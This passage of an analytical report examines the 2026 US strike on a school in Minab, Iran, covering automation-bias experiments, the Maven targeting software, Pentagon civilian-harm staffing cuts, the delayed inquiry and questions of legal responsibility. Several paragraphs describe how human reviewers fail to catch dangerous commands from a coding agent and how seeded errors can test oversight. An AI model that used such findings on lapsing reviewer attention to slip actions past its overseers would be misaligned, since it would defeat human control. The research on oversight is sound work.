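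The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. Earlier studies disagree on whether hurried people rely on automation more or less. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple claim that hurried reviewers approve whatever a machine recommends, although the pathologists had only 20 images to judge rather than a queue of hundreds.

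A slower danger is loss of skill, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". A machine that takes over routine work leaves people to supervise it but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes this as a long-term risk for doctors. Loss of skill probably explains little about Iran, because many of the analysts must have learned their work before Maven became common. It could matter much more for officers who have never built a target folder by hand.

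### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, judging by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

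People changed their answer about 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates count every changed answer, including any switch to the right one, so they don't measure mistakes. People also did not simply defer to machines, since they switched more often for a thoroughly tested human adviser than for a thoroughly tested AI.

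In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The researchers focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and members of the public in 9.0%. Both figures look low partly because the AI was right about half the time. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

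The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably inflated, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

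The cadets' results are the best evidence that training can protect officers from automation bias, but they may not apply to a targeting cell. The cadets were student volunteers with no lives at stake. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an officer reviewing a Maven recommendation sees the machine's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. The cadet experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

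Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate, but it would not have protected them from an overconfident system like the Air Force's experimental targeting model.

### Experts and people supervising language models

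Doctors offer a closer parallel in one respect, because they are professionals judging cases in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment does not measure how often people would receive bad advice.

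Language models can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The doctors had 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% for their reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case. This is close to the 14 minutes per target in the calculation above, so a reviewer with that much time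 could still be misled.

Advice from a language model can nevertheless do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. A fair criticism of Maven would consider the mistakes analysts would make without the software as well as those it introduces.

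The study whose task most resembles that of an officer working through a queue of machine recommendations is about computer programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers supervised an AI that asked permission for each command it wanted to run. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

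Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the human approvals, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An officer approving a lethal strike has far more reason to concentrate, so 13.6% would be a poor estimate of CENTCOM's catch rate. The decline during a session is more relevant. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review with a similar implication, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

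Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining very confident, in some cases because they had run only general checks that could not have revealed the problem. An outdated target record is a similar hidden defect because it produces no error message.

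### An invented example of how errors survive review

No one outside the military can calculate how many wrong targets got through review in Iran. The number depends on how many targets were proposed, what share of them were wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers missed. The percentages in the following example are invented. Suppose staff propose 13,000 targets, roughly the number American forces struck, and 1% are wrong, meaning that the site does not match its description in the target folder. If reviewers catch 80% of those 130 wrong targets, 26 are still struck, compared with 65 if they catch half.

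| Proposals that are wrong | Strikes left if reviewers catch 80% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (65 targets) | 13 | about 33 | about 56 |
| 1% (130 targets) | 26 | 65 | about 112 |
| 2% (260 targets) | 52 | 130 | about 224 |

More accurate software could lead to more wrong strikes if it made reviewers complacent. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would halve the number of wrong strikes if reviewers still caught 80% of the errors. But if they came to trust the better software and caught only 50%, the number would rise from 26 to about 33.

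A second reviewer may also help less than expected. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, together they miss a quarter, or about 33 of the 130 wrong targets. But if both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing the first missed. That would leave 65 wrong targets, and adding more reviewers would do little to reduce that number.

Replacing the invented inputs with real ones would require the Pentagon to disclose how many targets staff and software proposed, how many were wrong, how many of the wrong ones reviewers caught, and how many reviewers there were. It would also have to investigate a random sample of strikes, because a mistaken strike on an empty building would not appear in reports of civilian deaths. The number of correct targets that reviewers rejected would help too, since reviewers could catch every wrong target simply by rejecting everything.

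### What would make a review real

A military could set a minimum time for each review, or limit the number of targets a team may approve in a shift. The shift limit would be harder to evade, because an officer can meet a minimum time by opening a folder and waiting. The experiments only partly support these measures. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors worse, but the doctors in Pakistan made many errors even with more than twelve minutes per case. The steep decline in catches after 50 requests suggests that frequent breaks and shorter queues could matter as much as the time spent on each target.

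The strongest evidence supports giving reviewers information that did not come through the system they are checking. Chanda and colleagues studied cases where a physician had the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one. When physicians thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, 23 of 25 kept their own. When at least one source seemed to support it, only 8 of 23 did. The numbers are small, but the result suggests a risk in target folders where the same software supplies both the recommendation and the links to the evidence.

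Explanations and better displays do not reliably make people more accurate when they check AI output. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate overall. AI explanations would therefore not fully resolve Maoz's objection about opacity unless users could also check them.

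A warning from a separate system may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy rate and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Because they saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped. Three models could all rate a target folder green if they read the same old record. A recent satellite picture would be a more independent check if the reviewer examined it before seeing the recommendation.

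There is little direct evidence on giving reviewers the right to refuse, because people in experiments can refuse without angering a superior. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single step but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans contain more to disagree with, but people may also find it easier to object before work has started. This suggests reviewers should be able to veto a target when someone nominates it, as well as just before the strike.

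Institutional pressure can also override a careful reviewer's judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions will follow even if nobody has automation bias. A right to refuse would have to let a single reviewer's objection keep a target off the list until someone answers it. Hegseth's January strategy encouraged the opposite by rewarding the use of AI.

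*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a common principle that civilian AI agents should pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded human decision. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. Such records would have helped after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, when CENTCOM could not say whether AI had contributed to the strike.

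The case for written reasons rests more on accountability than on proof that they improve judgement. They would also be of little use if a language model wrote them. A useful rule would require reviewers to name, in their own words, at least one piece of evidence they checked outside the folder.

A military could test its reviewers with seeded errors, inserting false target folders into the queue and counting how many they reject. Anthropic did something similar with its dangerous commands, none of which could run, and airport security services test screeners with images of fictitious weapons. The false folders should resemble likely mistakes, such as a former barracks that is now a school, and the system would have to block them automatically before anyone could act on them.

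Adding 50 seeded folders to a queue of 13,000 would lengthen it by less than half a per cent, and would let a military distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence. The test would measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error the military had thought to include. Reviewers who knew that any folder might be a test would probably also look more carefully.

### When delay costs lives

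The military responds that a slow review can also kill people. An Iranian launcher that survives because an officer is still reading may fire at a city or a base. Nobody would want a reviewer to delay the threat warnings that AI relayed to American aircrews, either. Hill and Gerras argue that in a fast war between forces with masses of drones and sensors, even small human delays accumulate and make later recommendations out of date. They think militaries will probably end up giving machines control of some lethal decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents would be much use against an enemy like China.

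These arguments are much weaker for fixed buildings. Ten extra minutes on each of 1,000 fixed targets would take about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift each for 14 more reviewers. They could work in parallel and do much of the checking before the war began, so the checks would mainly require more staff and would not have to delay the strikes.

A sensible rule would therefore exempt urgent targets from the minimum review time but still require a live image or some other independent confirmation. Officers under pressure might then label too many targets urgent. Commanders could discourage this by checking afterwards how many of the "urgent" launchers had been preparing to fire.

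## The dispute over whether AI or the Pentagon was at fault, April to September 2026

Better reviews help only if a military wants them, and Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued that the Pentagon no longer wanted them in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 23 April (Crootof, 2026). She considered it irrelevant whether software had helped to select the school in Minab. American forces had killed civilians by mistake long before they had such software. The Pentagon had then built offices to prevent these mistakes, but had dismantled them under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

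Crootof's main precedents are two American attacks in Afghanistan. In October 2015 a gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for more than an hour and killed 42 people. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Crootof says the operators in both cases interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation that their target was legitimate. The US government called Kunduz a "tragic incident" and Kabul a "tragic mistake", and she expected it to use a similar phrase for Minab.

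Crootof thinks bad data probably led to the strike on the school, and that AI turns bad data into bad decisions faster and on a larger scale while making people more confident in those decisions. But her main argument is that if the Pentagon chooses targets carelessly, removing the software would not fix that.

Her use of the *Vincennes* disaster as an example of automation bias is doubtful. She says the ship's system mislabelled the airliner and the crew deferred to it, but Kahn and colleagues give the opposite account. Her argument doesn't depend on this example, because her best evidence is a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so a military that wants to win has its own reasons to look for mistakes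 like the one at Minab.

### The civilian harm cuts

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted an action plan in August 2022 with 133 tasks to complete by September 2025. It placed small teams in the regional commands to map where civilians live and work, update the no-strike list and investigate reports of deaths. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near Washington was to support them. Crootof counts about 166 people hired for this work, while ProPublica counts around 200 assigned to it.

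Former staff told ProPublica in March that about 90% of the mission was gone. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. ProPublica does not say whether the replacements arrived before the first strikes on 28 February, so it is unclear how many people were doing this work then.

The 90% figure is an estimate by people who lost their jobs, but official figures also show a large cut. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September 2025. The department describes this as a cut of roughly two thirds, but by its own numbers it was more than three quarters.

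According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, two senior officials sent Hegseth proposals for major changes to the programme in February 2025, but he had still not announced a decision in April 2026. Offices nevertheless acted as though he had decided to end it. They stopped funding a data platform due to start in October 2025, the programme's steering committee stopped meeting, and an official at one command said it had largely shed its programme staff by March. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may be failing to follow a civilian harm policy required by federal law, and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the plan was necessary.

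A Pentagon spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department was still committed to minimising civilian harm and obeying the law. Ten Democratic lawmakers disagreed in a July letter quoted by The Intercept (2026), writing that the administration had "defunded and impeded civilian protection efforts", potentially in violation of federal law.

Crootof slightly overstates how much the Pentagon had built before the cuts and how much of it the cuts eliminated. She writes that the Pentagon's new institutions closed, but the centre still exists because closing it would require Congress's approval. Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, told ProPublica that it has no "mission or mandate or budget". The Pentagon had also never finished building the programme. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, and hiring had been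 slow. The steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024.

It is hard to know whether a full team would have spotted the school. Former staff say they would have begun mapping Iran's civilian surroundings months earlier, when the orders to plan a campaign went out, and would have checked the no-strike list as part of that work. Such a search should find a school with its own website and brightly painted walls. The wrong entry survived 2023 and 2024, when the programme was at its strongest, but this is weaker evidence that a full team would have missed the school than it seems, because the detailed mapping was supposed to start only once a campaign was in preparation.

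Some critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and the ordinary targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders. Those rules were in force when the missiles hit the school in Minab, which counts against the critics' argument. A ten-person team would probably have improved the children's chances, but CENTCOM covers about twenty countries, and ten people could not have rechecked every building on a list of thousands.

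### The analyst's note and the two databases

In late June Bloomberg reported that someone in American intelligence had noticed the change at Minab years earlier. *Обо всем знали* (2026), on InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign news, summarised the report on 28 June. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a fuller version from the *Los Angeles Times*. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody changed its entry.

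Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. In The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged "changes". Senator Tim Kaine (2026) of Virginia wrote to Hegseth that the analyst had raised concerns about the accuracy of the military label, while AP said the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note identifying it as a school should have been enough to remove it from the list, whereas a note that the site had changed would have been a reason to look again.

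The official record is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand. When an analyst records a discovery in a separate tool, MIDB doesn't change until someone else sees the note, accepts it and edits the entry. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

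The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. MARS might have helped if engineers had connected it to the analyst's tool. But a faster database could also have shown the old label and the new note side by side, leaving an analyst to decide which was right and record the decision.

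*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the pseudonymous blogger dolos, offers a plausible explanation of how the error lasted so long. The whole naval compound probably had one number in MIDB, with several aim points inside it, including one on the building that later became the school. Planners would have copied the aim points into a standing plan for war with Iran and kept them there through successive crises. This is guesswork, but it fits a former senior defence official's account in a *Guardian* story, which Reader Supported News reposted as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official said that specialists designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, and may not look at them again until someone is considering a strike.

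Old satellite imagery does not fully explain the mistake. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder, the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then a wall had separated the school from the base for at least three years, and the play area was visible from above. The New York Times (2026) had also noted in March that watchtowers near the building were gone. If the seven-year figure is right, even the outdated imagery contained good evidence of the change, and someone either did not look closely or did not ask what the wall was for.

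The DIA did not directly answer questions about the database's flaws, but a spokesperson said its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. Shanahan helped bring AI into targeting, so he has some reason to blame commanders instead of software. But the shortage he describes began well before Hegseth's cuts or the war, and target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

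### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, knowing that their information was old. Its three sources said the commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to Common Dreams, the sources said officials had received messages that the target intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update everything before the war began.

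Two of the sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. This is the most damaging allegation in the affair because commanders who bypass a warning choose to accept the risk that some of the entries are wrong, whereas they could not have seen that an analyst had put a note in the wrong tool.

The allegation also bears on whether CENTCOM asked for the intelligence behind its targets to be vetted, which Bloomberg's June report left unclear. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but American doctrine makes this particular check optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. If commanders bypassed messages telling them to vet targets again, at least some first-day targets probably went without an up-to-date check.

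The commanders may have had a better excuse than the word "expediency" suggests. The reported warnings were about the age of the data, and nobody has said that any of them mentioned a school. If most Iranian entries were old, the same warning would have appeared on hundreds of targets and told commanders little about any one of them. Even so, they should have sorted the list and first checked the sites that shared a block with houses, schools or clinics. The United States chose the day the war started, and the strike on the naval base could have waited a week.

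### The September findings

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing officials involved in it. The account was out by 19 September, when Iranian state television's site carried PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). The fullest English summary is Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. According to Erfan, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The Russian daily Vedomosti (2026) lists much the same causes but omits the staffing cuts. A French technology site identifies the AI software as Maven.

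Some headlines went well beyond these findings. Erfan's headline said the Pentagon blamed AI, although the Pentagon had published nothing and the officials named AI as one of several causes. The French article's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike, but the article's summary says only that excessive use of Maven contributed. No account indicates how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

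"Overreliance" could mean that staff assumed whatever Maven displayed was current, or that commanders used Maven to replace checks that people no longer had time to do. The second is closer to Erfan's description of software doing work that used to take analysts hours. A clear date beside every entry might fix the first problem, but the second would require more analysts or fewer targets.

The September findings and CNN's report could both be right. Staff could have trusted software too much while commanders ignored warnings on their screens. The same officer could also do both, because an officer in a hurry has good reason to welcome a finished target with coordinates and a matching weapon, and to resent an alert that would send it back. Crootof's explanation of the Afghan strikes, that people accept whatever confirms their plans, fits this better than automation bias does.

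Palantir built the platform, but the DIA was responsible for the record and CENTCOM for approving the strike. Palantir can hardly be at fault for a label it did not write and could not correct. It does share responsibility for how its product displays labels, since an entry that nobody has checked since 2013 should look different from one from last week. Nobody has published what CENTCOM's staff saw when they opened the Minab target in Maven, or whether the screen showed the entry's age.

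### Where AI entered the chain of errors

The reports from March to September are enough to reconstruct most of what went wrong. The table lists each failure and whether AI caused it, sped it up or could have caught it.

| What went wrong | Did AI cause it? | Did AI speed it up? | Could software have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the record after the wall went up, by 2016 | No | No | Yes, by comparing old and new images |
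| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | No | No | Yes, with an ordinary data link |
| Later reviews left the military label in place | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, by checking public maps |
| The Pentagon lost most of its civilian harm staff in 2025 | No | No | Only partly, since software could not replace them all |
| Planners put the building on the first day's list | Unknown | Probably | Yes, by showing the age of the entry |
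| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | No | Possibly | The warnings were there |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | In part | Yes | Only with newer information than the record held |

The original error predates the software. The wall was up by 2016, and the Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017.

AI most likely contributed by lengthening the target list without adding anyone to check it. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts can update 600 entries before a war. If planners can prepare only 600 targets by hand, analysts can check them all. But if software lets planners prepare 1,000, 400 go forward with old information, and someone has to decide whether to strike them anyway.

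The school might have been hit even without Maven. A Revolutionary Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would have been high on any American target list, so the compound would probably have been a target anyway. With a shorter list, though, somebody might have had time to notice that one of the compound's buildings now had its own wall and entrance.

The argument that AI could have prevented the strike on the school is stronger than the argument that AI caused it. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Albergotti had made a similar point in March. Such a check would raise false alarms and miss places that are not on a map, but there was plenty in Minab for it to flag.

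The Pentagon had been working on something similar. The Department of War reports that the civilian protection centre was developing a layer for Maven that would show the civilian environment on the same map officers use for targeting. The centre also built an AI assistant for analysing civilian data. In an Army exercise, a version connected to Maven cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and there is no sign that CENTCOM had either tool ready for Iran. Still, some of the people who lost their jobs in the civilian harm cuts had been building AI to make Maven safer, so the choice between more AI and more protective staff was partly a false one.

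Another tool would have been useless if commanders had bypassed it too. By July, the known failures included going ahead with the strike despite an analyst's correct observation and a set of warnings about old data. The targeting process lacked a rule to keep a fixed site off the target list while a doubt about it was unresolved.

The account that blamed "humans, not AI" was right that the error began with people, but less accurate about how they had failed. Semafor's sources said in March that analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite pictures, but at least one had noticed them, and the organisation lost the information. If Bloomberg's sources described the inquiry correctly, the account was also wrong to clear AI altogether.

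The evidence for the "AI did it" account is weaker. In the spring, Klare reported critics' claim that overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors. The September findings partly support that claim, but not the stronger one that an algorithm chose the school. An officer could rely too heavily on Maven by treating an old human judgement as current, and that is probably what happened at Minab.

Crootof's position therefore holds up best, though blaming the Pentagon should include blaming it for how it used AI. Her title contrasts the Pentagon with AI, but it was the Pentagon that relied too heavily on Maven. Pentagon leaders decided how fast to introduce the software, how many people would check its output and what would happen when a warning appeared.

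### The delays in the inquiry

The military knew the basic facts early. According to PressTV, officials involved in the inquiry said their colleagues knew within hours that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". Yet on 7 March, a week after the strike, President Trump was still blaming Iran.

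The military assesses the results of a major strike in three stages, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported on 16 July in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. It finished the first two within a week, and they indicated American responsibility. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Leaders had still not ordered this stage in early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

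A US official told Cohen that the strike clearly needed a thorough inquiry, so the Pentagon had assigned one to a general outside CENTCOM, independent of any agency with a role in the attack. The official said this inquiry replaced the third stage. That explanation was reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty record and there was a case for keeping it at a distance. But one source said both reviews could have gone ahead together, with the DIA's analysis used as evidence.

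It also became harder to argue that the investigation was independent once the general had finished it. The findings went in April to CENTCOM, which had approved the strike and still held them in July. The official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources suspected the delay was damage control. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

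CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see investigators' interviews with service members involved in the strike. Sources told Cohen that the interviews could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran to avoid similar mistakes.

Officials kept suggesting that the investigation was nearly over. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July AP wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. In mid-July Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

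On 24 July Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August where the report was in the review process, who still had to sign it, and why the school had stayed on the list after an analyst raised concerns. The report was still unreleased on 20 September, five months after it reached CENTCOM, and no version appears to be public as of the start of December.

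## Who is legally responsible when an AI-assisted strike kills civilians

Rebecca Crootof argues for blaming the Pentagon, but her argument leaves open who is legally responsible for Minab. Showing that a state owes reparations requires very different proof from sending a person to prison. On the public evidence, the United States very probably broke international law when it bombed the school. The case against any individual is much weaker and depends on records that the Pentagon has not released.

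### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has the same duty under customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. A state can't normally escape a customary rule by staying out of a treaty that contains it. Just Security points out in a guide to the war that the rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting. The legal test for this strike is therefore the same whether the war as a whole was illegal or justified.

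What is feasible depends on the time, staff and information available, and a fixed building like the one at Minab allows far more checking than a launcher about to fire. Joseph Orenstein argued on 26 March, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, that the duty requires target data to be at least reasonably current. He found that requirement hard to reconcile with a strike based on a record years out of date, when unclassified satellite pictures showed that the building had changed.

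The US military's earlier practice supports him. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American forces had in recent years relied on several intelligence sources, used teams that advised them about nearby civilians, and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike. It is difficult to call these precautions infeasible when the same military was taking them a few years earlier.

The best defence is that CENTCOM's staff could not have thoroughly rechecked every first-day target in the last days before the war, but it is a weak one because planners also decided how long the target list would be.

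### Honest mistakes, failed precautions and war crimes

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians, according to Lawfare, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called the strike a mistake. Even if they are right, that rules out only the gravest charge, deliberate targeting. The table gives four versions of what an officer might have known when approving a strike on a building that turned out to be a school.

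| What the officer knew | Did the attack break the law? | Could the officer be guilty of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had just checked the record against new pictures, and the school opened the next day | Disputed | No |
| The record was years old, and the officer never thought about what might have changed | Yes | No |
| The record was years old, and the officer realised that civilians might well be inside | Yes | In some courts |
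| The building was a working school | Yes | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about whether a careful officer who mistakes civilians for a military target is legally responsible. This is because, as Orenstein explains, international law requires that the target actually be military, whereas the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Lawyers also disagree about recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk. The UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that a reckless attack on civilians can be a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, so one court might convict an officer whom the other would acquit.

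Orenstein concluded that the Minab strike was a failure of precautions but, on the facts then known, not a war crime, because nobody involved appeared to have known that the building was a school. Two days earlier, Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, had come closer to alleging a crime. She agreed that failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime, but argued that a gross failure can be evidence of what people intended or which risks they accepted. In her view, checks at Minab were so obviously neglected, and the outcome was so easy to foresee, that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they had at least knowingly accepted the risk.

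That inference was premature in March. Anyone who looked at a recent picture would have seen the painted walls, but the evidence suggested that nobody had looked, and people can't consciously accept a risk they haven't noticed. Amnesty International (2026) wrote that the US authorities "could, and should, have known" the building was a school. This describes negligence, which is enough to put the state in breach but not to convict an officer of a war crime. Bo's argument became stronger in July, when CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of their data.

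Trumbull (2026) argued in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. The Minab strike supports this argument, because legal responsibility depends so much on what officers knew, and the Pentagon holds the records. Diane Marie Amann of the University of Oxford and Tom Dannenbaum of Stanford returned to the case in November. Their *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), published on 17 November, examines whether the available evidence shows a violation of international humanitarian law. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), published the next day, deals with American accountability. Treating the two questions separately makes sense because the United States could have broken the law without any individual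 American having committed a crime.

### The UN mission's finding in September

The most serious official accusation came on 17 September from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an AP report in Gulf News, says the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

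The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. It also found that the building, which was about 72 metres from the naval facility and separated from it by a wall, was plainly civilian. It therefore concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted "recklessly". Neither the United States nor Israel answered the mission's requests for information, according to Dominican Republic Post's *United Nations says US may have committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. The investigators relied on satellite images, verified videos, weapons analysis and witness accounts.

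The mission did not accuse the United States of knowingly bombing schoolchildren. It had judged Israel's June 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison more harshly, calling it a war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" (Arab News, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*).

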